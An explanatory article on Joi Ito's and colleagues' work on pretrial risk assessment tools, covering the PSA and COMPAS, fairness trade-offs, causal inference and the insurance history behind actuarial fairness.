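# Joi Ito's work on algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice

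## What are risk assessment tools, and how did Joi Ito come to work on them?

A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, into a score for the chance of a later event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Courts across the United States use these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and in many places for sentencing and parole as well. Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on these tools with colleagues at MIT and Harvard between 2017 and 2019. The group came to argue that courts should use data to find out what reduces crime and missed court dates instead of predicting who is dangerous. Their work began after a public dispute over whether one tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants.

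### The decision before trial

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the defendant, who has not been convicted in the case, waits for trial at home or in jail. American courts have traditionally used cash bail, in which the defendant puts up money to go free and risks losing it by failing to return to court. Release then depends on whether defendants have the money, regardless of the danger they pose.

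By the mid-2010s, few reformers defended this arrangement. In *AI isn’t a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*, a 2018 Wired column, Ito wrote that everyone from the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, to the Koch brothers, who fund conservative causes, wanted fewer people incarcerated. Liberals objected that the system was racist, while conservatives thought it was inefficient. Both could cite prison statistics. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, counts about 1.56 million people in state and federal prisons at the end of 2014. Black Americans made up 13% of the population and 37% of those prisoners, and prisons in 40 states cost $39.5 billion a year.

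Risk scores looked like a replacement for bail that both camps could accept. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018), the main paper from Ito's group, describes the change as one from a "resource-based" approach, which depends on ability to pay, to a "risk-based" one. New Jersey adopted a pretrial tool for this purpose. There was also good evidence for using statistics over instinct. Flores and colleagues cite research going back to 1954 in which formulas predicted reoffending better than unaided professional judgment. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, describes a simulation on five years of New York City arrests in which an algorithm cut pretrial jailing by 40% with no rise in crime.

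### From nine facts to three scores

Developers build a tool by collecting records of past defendants whose outcomes they already know and using a statistical procedure to calculate how much weight to give each fact. The method is actuarial, as in insurance, so a score reflects how often the event occurred among similar people in the records.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, is a good one to look at because its rules are public. The Arnold foundation built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*. It uses nine factors, all of them age, the current charge or criminal and court history, to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the national association of criminal defence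 lawyers, give the points. Take an imaginary 22-year-old whom police arrest for shoplifting while an earlier charge is still pending:

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One past misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony or violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
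| One missed court date in the last two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed date | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence of 14 days or more | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

A second chart converts the totals into the results in the last row. If the defendant had been 23 at the time of the arrest, the new-arrest total would fall to 5 points and the score to 4. The pending charge, an accusation no court has yet tested, adds the most points in that column. The table doesn't show why the defendant missed court. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the project that maintains the tool, defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. That definition covers people who fled as well as people who forgot or had nobody to look after their children.

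The judge receives a report with the result for each of the nine factors and the three scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid combining the scores into one. They also forbid calculating them by hand, because people make mistakes. Before a jurisdiction starts using the PSA, local officials must write their own Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, matches scores of 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest with release on a promise to return, and scores of 5 and 6 with supervision by pretrial services. The judge does not have to follow the matrix.

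Numbers on a short scale are easy to misread. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of people in the top level are charged with a new offence while on release, though a judge might reasonably take level 5 to mean a chance of 80% or more.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. Its scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs, but none is about race. The company kept its calculations secret.

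In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published the results of its own test. Its reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The resulting article, *Machine Bias*, opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle scored 8 out of 10, while a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

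Two cases prove little, but the pattern held across the county. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the counts, treating any score of 5 or more as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
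| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly labeled higher-risk. Northpointe cited the last row in reply, arguing that Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk had new arrests at about the same rate. Flores and colleagues, who had no stake in COMPAS and did not endorse it, reanalyzed the data and agreed with the company on this point. The rates of new arrest for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. A score is called calibrated when people with the same score have the same rate of the event, whatever their group.

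They also criticized ProPublica for combining medium and high scores. But ProPublica had also run the test with only the high scores counted, and the racial gap grew to about three to one. They further objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for pretrial defendants. That seems right, but Broward County was using them on pretrial defendants, so the criticism applies at least as much to the county as to ProPublica.

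### Why both sides could be right

The two sides agreed on nearly all the numbers but divided them differently. Northpointe asked how many people with the label had a new arrest, while ProPublica asked how many people without a new arrest had received the label. When base rates differ, good results on the first question tend to produce unequal results on the second.

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second will have a new arrest. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags will have a new arrest, as will 20% of the people it does not flag, so its labels mean the same thing in each. If it flags *x* people in the first group, then 0.6*x* + 0.2(100 − *x*) must equal 50, so *x* is 75. In the second group, the sum must equal 30, so *x* is 25.

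| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 45 | 15 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 30 | 10 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 5 | 15 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 20 | 60 |
| **False positive rate** | **30/50 = 60%** | **10/70 = 14%** |

The first group has more people above the line, including more who are there by mistake, and it has fewer harmless people overall. A larger share of its harmless people therefore end up above the line, even though nobody has deliberately skewed the scores.

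Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into a formula. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who have the event, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same in two groups and *p* is not, then FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. With the Broward base rates the first term is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. So even a tool with equal PPV and equal false negative rates would have produced a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica measured was 1.9 times. (Calibration at every score does not quite guarantee equal PPV above a cut-off, because one group may have more people at the very top. The later version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), keeps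 the two properties apart.)

In the same months, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They set three conditions for a score: it is calibrated within each group, people who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who have it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

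To see why, let *a* be a group's average score among people without the event and *b* its average score among people with it. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal its base rate, *p*, so *p* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*, or *a* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *b*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups while *p* differs, the only solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The exception for equal base rates is also of little use, since the simplest way to use it is to give everybody the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can roughly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

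ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presents the results as a far-reaching critique of the tools, but Chouldechova warned against abandoning data-driven methods because of bad headlines. She also noted that the harm depends on what a court does with the score. If a flag means jail, then in the example above 60% of the harmless people in the first group go to jail, compared with 14% in the second. If a flag means an offer of help, the same error rates mean that more people get help they didn't need. The algebra can't determine which of these a court should choose, and Ito's group took up that question of purpose.

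### The Initiative and Ito's part

In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta put $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. They chose Ito's Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had co-founded, as its academic anchors. The anchors' joint programme became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the anchors received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million in first grants that July, with criminal justice as one of three core areas.

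At the launch, Ito still described the problem as bias. The MIT Media Lab quotes him asking how to keep machines from learning to "perpetuate and amplify the same human biases that plague society". The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later described its work on justice differently, asking how causal modelling might change the role of automation in criminal justice.

The project that took up this question was Humanizing AI in Law (HAL), at the Media Lab. The MIT Media Lab's *Humanizing AI in Law (HAL)* page lists six members: Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Madars Virza, the programme manager Natalie Saltiel, Ito and Zittrain. All but Saltiel are authors of the 2018 paper. The group's main public work, with Ito's role in each piece, was as follows:

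- **November 2017:** a letter to Massachusetts legislators about risk assessment tools. Ito was one of several signatories from Harvard and MIT.
- **February 2018:** *Interventions over Predictions*, the case for studying causes. Barabas was first author and presented it; Ito was third of five.
- **May 2018:** the Wired column on crystal balls and mirrors, which brought the paper's argument to a general audience. Ito was sole author.
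- **February 2019:** a Wired column on how "fair" algorithms can still discriminate, again by Ito alone.
- **July 2019:** a statement by 27 researchers on flaws in pretrial tools. Barabas, Dinakar and Colin Doyle, without Ito, wrote the post that the MIT Media Lab published about it.

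## Why did Ito and his co-authors want causes instead of risk scores?

The argument over COMPAS had come down to a choice between two measures of fairness. Barabas and colleagues thought this was the wrong argument, because asking whether a score is accurate or biased assumes that courts should be predicting crime at all. In *Interventions over Predictions*, they asked what the scores were for. They wanted courts to treat risk as something that can change, and to use data to find out what causes it to change.

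Ito and his co-authors think the justice system itself partly drives a person's risk of reoffending. Time in jail can make people lose their jobs and weaken their family ties, which makes later crime more likely. A new arrest then raises their next risk score, which makes another stay in jail more likely. Ito and his co-authors draw on studies of courts that assign cases to judges at random, so that similar defendants face strict or lenient judges by chance. One of these studies found that high bail, which often keeps people in jail, increases reoffending in the long run.

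### From treatment to prediction and back

American courts and prisons have used risk assessments since the 1920s. Barabas and colleagues, following other scholars, divide them into four generations. In the first, trained professionals interviewed offenders about a standard list of topics to work out what treatment might help, but had no statistical check on their conclusions. By the 1970s, critics found these assessments subjective and inaccurate, and many people in the prison system had decided that no treatment worked.

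The second generation of tools introduced regression, a statistical procedure that finds how much weight to give each fact to best predict an outcome. It can be used without knowing why a fact matters. Developers favoured age and criminal record, which seem objective and predict well but can't be changed by treatment. A tool built on them can provide a reason not to release someone, but little guidance on how to make release safer. The PSA, which uses nine facts about age, charges and court history, is one such tool.

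In the 1980s a third generation of tools added "criminogenic needs", such as unemployment and drug use. These predicted less well, but officials could do something about them. A fourth generation in the 1990s added traits that affect how a person responds to treatment, such as self-esteem or a psychological disorder. By 2018 most tools followed this mixed model, which criminologists call risk-need-responsivity.

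So the aim had moved back towards treatment while the method was still regression, and Ito and his co-authors base their technical case on that mismatch. They also apply this argument to pretrial decisions, which most people regard as pure forecasting. A judge deciding on release also chooses the conditions, and each condition is an attempt to change what happens next.

### Where regression misleads

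Regression would be a reasonable method if prediction were the only aim. It becomes a problem when officials use its weights to decide which factors to treat.

One fault of risk scores is that they use a single formula for everybody. Developers keep a fact about a person in the formula if it improves overall accuracy, and they have tested the theories behind these tools largely on white men. The formula can therefore leave out a cause of crime that matters mainly for women, such as childhood sexual abuse. This seems the easiest fault to fix, since developers could fit a separate formula for women.

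Regression also misses causes that nearly everyone in the records shares. Prins and Reich (2018), in *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?*, distinguish the causes of crime from the causes of differences between individuals. Suppose almost everyone a county arrests is poor. Poverty then can't help the formula separate those who will be arrested again from those who won't, so it gets almost no weight, even if it is why most of them got into trouble. The formula relies instead on attitudes and habits, which vary between people, and these become the targets of treatment.

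The remaining fault is that regression can make a side effect look like a cause. The 2018 paper's example also comes from Prins and Reich. Heavy policing leads to more rearrests and makes people resent the police. Risk tools count that resentment as a sign of antisocial thinking. The resentment predicts rearrest well, though it may not cause any rearrests.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 people live under heavy policing, where 40% have a new arrest and 80% resent the police. The other 50 live under light policing, where 10% have a new arrest and 20% resent the police. Within each group, resentful people are exactly as likely to have a new arrest as the others in their group.

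| | Heavy policing | Light policing | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful people | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| New arrests among them | 16 | 1 | 17 (34%) |
| Other people | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| New arrests among them | 4 | 4 | 8 (16%) |
| **All new arrests** | **20** | **5** | **25 (25%)** |

Resentful people are arrested again at about twice the rate of the others. But a programme that removed all resentment would leave the overall rate at 25%, because police would still make 20 arrests in the heavily policed half and 5 in the lightly policed half. An official who mistook the correlation for cause and effect would expect the programme to lower the rate to 16%. Policing everyone lightly would cut it to 10%.

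The error in this example comes more from leaving out the level of policing than from using regression. If the developer adds it to the formula, the weight on resentment falls to zero. A causal study that overlooked policing could go wrong in the same way.

Some evidence supports the link from policing to attitudes. Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment* summarises a study that followed 503 boys from childhood into early adulthood, in which each arrest increased their later antisocial traits. It is less certain that light policing would help. *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* treats it as clear that police presence and the threat of arrest deter crime, even if arrest itself sometimes leads to more of it. Light policing would also produce fewer arrests even if people committed just as many crimes, because police would catch fewer offenders.

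Barabas and colleagues expected machine learning to make these faults worse, although few tools used it at the time. A learning algorithm searches through more facts and more complicated combinations of them, and the developer keeps whatever improves the forecast. Models that people can interpret help explain where a score came from, but they don't show why people commit crimes or how many hours of therapy would lower someone's risk.

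### Trials, matching and two misreported studies

The authors' alternative is causal inference. Every person has two possible outcomes, one with a treatment and one without, and nobody can observe both. A randomised trial gets around this by assigning people to treatment by lot. The two groups are then alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of the treatment:

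effect = average outcome with treatment − average outcome without it

A new drug must go through randomized trials before it is sold. Only 16% of criminal justice interventions had been through one, according to a survey that Ito and his co-authors cite. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, they suggest matching, which means comparing treated people with similar untreated people.

Machine learning would still be useful for generating hypotheses. An algorithm might find that some overlooked factor strongly predicts reoffending, and researchers could then test whether changing that factor, or changing it earlier, affects reoffending.

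The paper's example of a trial is an experiment in Philadelphia, which it misreports as finding that light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, randomly assigned 1,559 people on probation or parole to normal or lighter supervision. The lighter version meant 2.4 office visits a year instead of 4.5, so even normal supervision was hardly intensive. After a year, 16.0% of the lightly supervised group and 15.0% of the others had a new charge, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Serious charges were rarer under light supervision, at 1.6% against 3.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

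The lighter scheme saved the department staff time. Its officers handled an average of 323 people each, compared with 135 under normal supervision, and there was no sign that crime increased.

The department had also used a predictive model to choose the participants. The model was a random forest, a machine learning method in which many decision trees vote on each case, and only people whom more than half of the trees classed as low risk could take part. The paper's example of an alternative to prediction therefore began with a prediction. Barnes and colleagues do support Ito and his co-authors on one important point, which is that evidence for a forecast doesn't show that a treatment works. Knowing that people are low risk doesn't show that they will stay that way with fewer visits, so the department ran the trial to find out.

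The paper's example of matching is a study of electronic monitoring in Florida. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (2010), Bales, Mann and colleagues compared 5,034 medium- and high-risk offenders who wore monitors with 266,991 who did not. They used 122 facts to estimate each person's chance of getting a monitor, then weighted the records so that the two groups looked alike. Monitoring reduced the risk of failing supervision by 31%, with a smaller effect for violent offenders. The results of any such study can be wrong if the groups differ in ways the records don't show, such as the judge's impression of each person in court.

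Ito and his co-authors also misreport this study in the 2018 paper. They describe the people in it as released defendants, but these people were under supervision after a conviction. They present the outcome as new criminal activity, but the 31% refers to failures of supervision, which include absconding. They also report that electronic monitoring worked better than satellite tracking (GPS), although GPS is a kind of electronic monitoring and had 6% fewer failures than the older radio tags. Their case for studying causes doesn't depend on these two examples, but they should have reported them correctly, since they want courts to follow the evidence on what works.

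### The crystal ball and the mirror

In his May 2018 Wired column, Ito wrote that algorithms were being used as crystal balls when they should be used as a mirror in which society examines itself. To illustrate the change, he asked, "What caused someone to miss a court date?" A risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court but doesn't give the reason, which might be a work shift or a lost letter.

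Critics of the tools feared that courts that gave up cash bail would instead make ankle monitors and compulsory drug tests conditions of release. A judge can't use a risk score to find out what these conditions do. In the column, Ito asked, for instance, whether an ankle monitor would stop a defendant from working while waiting for trial.

*Electronic Monitoring Reduces Recidivism* (National Institute of Justice, 2011) reports that 22% of the offenders whom the Florida researchers interviewed said they had lost a job because of monitoring. Some had to leave work and stand outside, often for 15 minutes, until the device regained its signal. The researchers interviewed only 105 offenders and did not choose them at random, so the percentage is rough. About a third of the monitored offenders would otherwise have gone to prison, where they could not have kept a job either. The bracelet was the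 milder option for them, but it is a new burden for a defendant whom the judge would otherwise have released without conditions.

Ito's other example comes from child welfare. In *Automating Inequality*, the writer Virginia Eubanks describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families when someone calls to report a concern about a child. The scores help staff decide whether to send a case worker. Much of the data comes from public agencies, which create a record each time a family applies for help such as food assistance. Poor families therefore have more records than rich ones, and poverty itself looks like a sign that a child is in danger. Ito imagines a child who could end up in state custody because her mother couldn't afford nappies.

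Even a more accurate score wouldn't identify the help this family needs. It might correctly predict that someone will report them again, and the useful response could still be to buy the nappies. Eubanks wanted the county to use its data to learn which kinds of help keep a home stable.

Ito's column is more moderate than the paper and easier to defend. *Interventions over Predictions* states in its abstract that "machine learning should not be used for prediction", whereas Ito accepted in the column that prediction can be useful and that knowing causes will not fix everything.

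### Scoring the judges

Two of Ito's co-authors, Barabas and Dinakar, later wrote a paper with Colin Doyle and JB Rubinovitz, but without Ito, on "studying up", anthropologists' term for research on people who hold power. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle et al., 2020) argued that researchers on algorithmic fairness should examine judges and courts as well as defendants.

Their case study came from their own work on pretrial risk assessment. In a related project, described as "speculative" on the MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* page, Barabas, Doyle, Rubinovitz and Rebekah Agwunobi built a tool that assigns risk scores to judges. According to *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, the tool predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution instead of a defendant's failure to appear. The team counted a failure whenever a bail decision left someone in jail for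 more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review it a day later if the person is still in jail.

The data came from an earlier study of bail decisions, which the state had halted because using court records to examine judges seemed too politically risky. The team added each judge's age, marital status and education from web searches, since risk tools often use such facts about defendants. They tried several kinds of model and kept the most accurate.

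The judge score reached an AUC of 79%, meaning it had a 79% chance of ranking a random case in which the event happened above a random case in which it didn't. Guessing would get 50%, and the team put the PSA's figure at 66.4%. The comparison is weak evidence of which tool is better made, because the two predict different things, and a judge's habits may be easier to predict than whether a defendant will miss a hearing. The judge score is also the kind of prediction that the 2018 paper criticised, and it is more useful for provoking debate than as a tool for the courts to adopt.

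### When a court needs a forecast

Some decisions do call for prediction, as the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, but deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing if dancing causes rain. Barabas and colleagues cite the paper for a different point, a warning that enthusiasm for machine learning may lead institutions to change their goals to suit the technology.

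A judge who can only release or jail a defendant is partly in the position of the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Jail stops people from skipping court, so the judge needs to predict who would skip it. Judges already make this prediction themselves. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on the economist Ashesh Rambachan's study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He also stresses that replacing them with an algorithm would not necessarily be better, since that depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

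Jail changes a person's later life, and judges usually have more than two options. When they can choose among conditions of release, the people at highest risk may not be the ones a condition helps. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants each. In one, 20 people would forget their court date, and reminders would cut that to 10. In the other, 50 people would miss court because they are hiding, and reminders wouldn't change that. A court that sent reminders only to the riskier group would prevent no missed dates.

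Court-date reminders are the clearest case for the group's approach. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023) describes a randomised trial of text messages with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The clients faced charges ranging from misdemeanours to felonies, or had violated the terms of their supervision. They already had lawyers who could remind them, and they attended the vast majority of hearings. Even so, 10–15% of scheduled court dates ended in a warrant for non-appearance, and nearly a third of the office's clients received at least one such warrant during 2022. In the trial, the reminders reduced jailing for missed dates. Texts are cheap enough to send to everyone, so a court doesn't need risk scores to decide who gets them.

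Supervision is scarcer, and someone has to decide who gets it. Corrections agencies usually follow the risk principle, which *Fetal alcohol spectrum disorder and Risk-Need-Responsivity Model* describes as giving more treatment to people with high scores and less to people with low ones. Philadelphia's first trial supports giving less to people with low scores, at least for office visits. The city then tested giving more to people with high scores. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, the researchers took men whom a forecast had newly classed as likely to commit a serious crime and randomly assigned 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to regular probation.

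Hyatt and Barnes found that the closely supervised men were just as likely to reoffend, and did so about as quickly. They were also more likely to abscond, violate probation and be incarcerated. Even if the forecast had picked out the right men, supervising them more closely was the wrong response.

Other treatments may suit high-risk people better. EGAP's *Reducing Reconvictions Among Released Prisoners* describes a British probation programme, Citizenship, that follows the risk-need-responsivity model. Reconvictions fell by 20% overall and by 34% among high-risk offenders. A risk score may well have helped to find the people who would benefit most here, though a gap between subgroups in one trial is fairly weak evidence. Only 38% of those assigned to the programme complied, so its effect on those who did may have been larger.

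## Why did Ito say that a "fair" algorithm can still discriminate?

In the 2018 paper, Ito and his co-authors treated the dispute over fair scores as a distraction from what courts should be doing. Ito addressed fairness directly in a February 2019 Wired column, *Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, where he argued that a score can be accurate and still unjust. By his account, American insurers had once won this argument by persuading people that accuracy and fairness were the same thing.

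Most of the history in the column comes from the historian Caley Horan, whose book *Insurance Era* came out in 2021. Ito credits her and Rodrigo Ochigame, an MIT doctoral student who pointed him to her research.

### Red lines and shared risk

Ito starts with the summer of 1967, when 159 riots broke out across the United States, mostly clashes between police and Black residents of poor neighbourhoods. President Johnson set up a panel on insurance in the affected areas, and its 1968 report described the effects of redlining. Insurers drew red lines on maps around districts they considered too risky to cover. Lenders required insurance, so people inside the lines couldn't borrow to buy, build or repair. The neighbourhoods then declined, which seemed to confirm that they were bad risks.

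The panel surveyed about 1,500 business owners and 1,500 homeowners in poor areas of six large cities. According to the Chicago Fed's *How FAIR Plans Confronted Redlining in America* (2023), over 40% of the business owners and nearly 30% of the homeowners had serious problems with property insurance. Congress responded with subsidies for states that set up plans to insure properties in any neighbourhood. But Ito writes that redlining continued and that insurers defended it with statistics about risk.

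By the mid-1970s the insurers also had a moral argument, which they called actuarial fairness. On this view, people should pay according to the measured risk of their group, so that "good risks" don't subsidise "bad risks". In older forms of insurance, by contrast, a village or church pooled its money and helped whoever had bad luck.

Ito notes that competition pushed insurers to keep refining their risk classes. Annuities show how this can happen. An annuity pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies, and women live longer on average. Suppose it pays $10,000 a year, and men collect for 16 years on average and women for 20. Ignoring interest, the average man costs the insurer $160,000 and the average woman $200,000. If equal numbers of men and women buy, the insurer can charge everyone $180,000 and break even. But a competitor can then offer men an annuity for $165,000. The men leave,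 and the first insurer has to charge the remaining women about $200,000.

Statistics can show whether women live longer, but not whether a woman should pay $40,000 more for the same yearly income. Ito thinks civil rights and feminist activists lost to the insurers because they argued about whether particular statistics were accurate, when they should have asked whether individual pricing was a good way to run an institution that everyone depends on.

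The history is more mixed than that. Deborah Dinner, who reviewed Horan's book for Jotwell in 2022, points out that women won two Supreme Court cases about employer pensions. The campaign for a federal law requiring the same prices for both sexes failed. Dinner also doubts that feminists could realistically have argued for shared risk in Congress at the height of the Reagan era.

An older case fits Ito's account better. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how life insurers began charging Black customers more in 1881 and used death rates to justify it. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to forbid this. His opponents cited the death rates. Chappelle and his allies instead pointed to what Black Americans could achieve in the future, and the bill passed. Five other states passed similar laws.

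Redlining is a weaker example for Ito than annuities, because the insurers who practised it were often wrong about the risk. The Chicago Fed describes them as judging whole areas by who lived there or by a few bad properties. From 1960, a plan in Boston had inspectors look at buildings one at a time. By August 1967 it had received about 25,000 requests for inspection, and insurers had declined only 2,040 applications. More accurate assessment was a large part of the remedy for redlining. Annuity insurers already had their facts right, so their critics had to argue about fairness.

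### From patrols to arrests to scores

Ito saw the same argument in Northpointe's reply to ProPublica that the COMPAS scores were fair because they were accurate. His first objection is that researchers usually judge accuracy by counting new arrests as reoffending, and arrests depend on where police are looking. He writes that people in rich neighbourhoods smoke as much pot as people in poor ones, but fewer police are there to arrest them.

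Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom use illegal drugs. The city sends 20 officers to the first and 10 to the second, and each officer makes two drug arrests a year. Police arrest 40 people in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. A tool built on these records would rate residents of the first as twice as likely to be arrested. It would be well calibrated, even though drug use is the same in both places.

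If the city now divides its 30 officers in proportion to arrests, it will again send 20 and 10, and the next year's arrests will match the forecast. The gap stays the same each year. If the city instead moves five more officers to the neighbourhood with more arrests, police will make 50 arrests there and 10 in the other, and the first neighbourhood will look five times as risky.

*Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) describes a similar problem with racial profiling. In the 1990s, police used crime statistics to justify stopping people based on their race. Further data showed that police were arresting Black and Latino people disproportionately, which police treated as a reason to watch them more closely.

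This loop applies more directly to predictive policing software, which Ito also discusses, because pretrial scores don't determine where police patrol. But the 2018 paper argued that courts can create their own loop when a stay in jail raises a person's next score. Detention can also raise later scores through convictions. Movva cites studies in which pretrial detention made conviction more likely, and the PSA adds points for past convictions.

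Ito's other objection would remain even if the records were perfect. Suppose crime really is higher in a neighbourhood because decades of redlining left it poor. An accurate score then harms the people who live there a second time, by rating them as higher risk. Ito writes that actuarial fairness would make it "fair" for people to spend more time in jail "simply because they are black". This overstates the point, since the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, and two defendants with identical answers get the same score. But the answers differ between groups partly because of past discrimination, and an accurate formula produces scores that reflect that difference.

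The parallel with insurance has limits. Courts don't compete for the safest defendants, so nothing forces them to sort people more and more finely. Sharing risk is also harder for a court than for an insurer, because the harm from a crime by someone on release falls mainly on the victim instead of being spread thinly across everyone, as a pooled premium is.

Ito concluded that no mathematical definition can settle what is fair, because the meaning of fairness changes with society. In his view, fairness must be "constantly audited, adapted, and debated in a democracy". He wanted the public to have a say in how institutions use algorithms, what goals they set for them and how they collect the data. He recognised that computer scientists had become more sophisticated than the insurers, since most now treat fairness and accuracy as separate goals that can conflict. He did not specify who would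 do the auditing or what power they would have.

### The case that algorithms expose discrimination

In the same month, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had helped prove that measures of fairness conflict, and Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar.

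They start from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. An employer who rejects a woman can make up a reason afterwards, or may not know the real one. Investigators can test an algorithm in a way they can't test a manager or a judge, by changing one fact in her application, running the algorithm again and seeing whether the result changes. They can do this for thousands of applicants.

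Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms. The "trainer" searches past data for the formula that best predicts some outcome, and the "screener" is the resulting formula, which scores new people. Bias in the screener has to come from people's choices about which outcome to predict, which facts to make available to the trainer, and which past cases and methods to use for training. If the law required organisations to keep records of these choices, outsiders could retrain the formula and find the source of a gap between groups.

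This depends on record-keeping. Without it, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also note that government agencies often buy tools from companies that want to keep the details secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

They also argue that an algorithm may need to know people's race or sex to treat them fairly. Suppose a company wants to predict sales, and its managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. A formula that can't use sex may treat the low ratings as evidence of poor work. If it can use sex, it will ignore the ratings for women, because they don't predict how much a woman sells.

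But this repair works only if the company measures sales correctly. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, arrests are a biased outcome, and a formula that includes race will predict more of them for Black defendants and may raise their scores. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that discrimination in past arrest records can carry over into a forecast. They also warn against training an algorithm to predict a human judgment instead of the thing it is supposed to measure, and an arrest is partly a police officer's judgment. Their framework therefore supports Ito's first objection. It also helps explain why he could state that objection so precisely. A risk tool's developers have to choose which outcome to predict, and critics can then question that choice.

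Kleinberg and colleagues disagree with Ito more about the implications. They think that an algorithm given the right data and the right outcome to predict removes the bias of an unstructured human decision and predicts better. They cite the New York simulation, in which an algorithm cut pretrial jailing without raising crime, and add that Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine out of ten jail inmates, would gain most. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to algorithms mainly because of who is in jail now, although the gains depend on judges following the forecasts.

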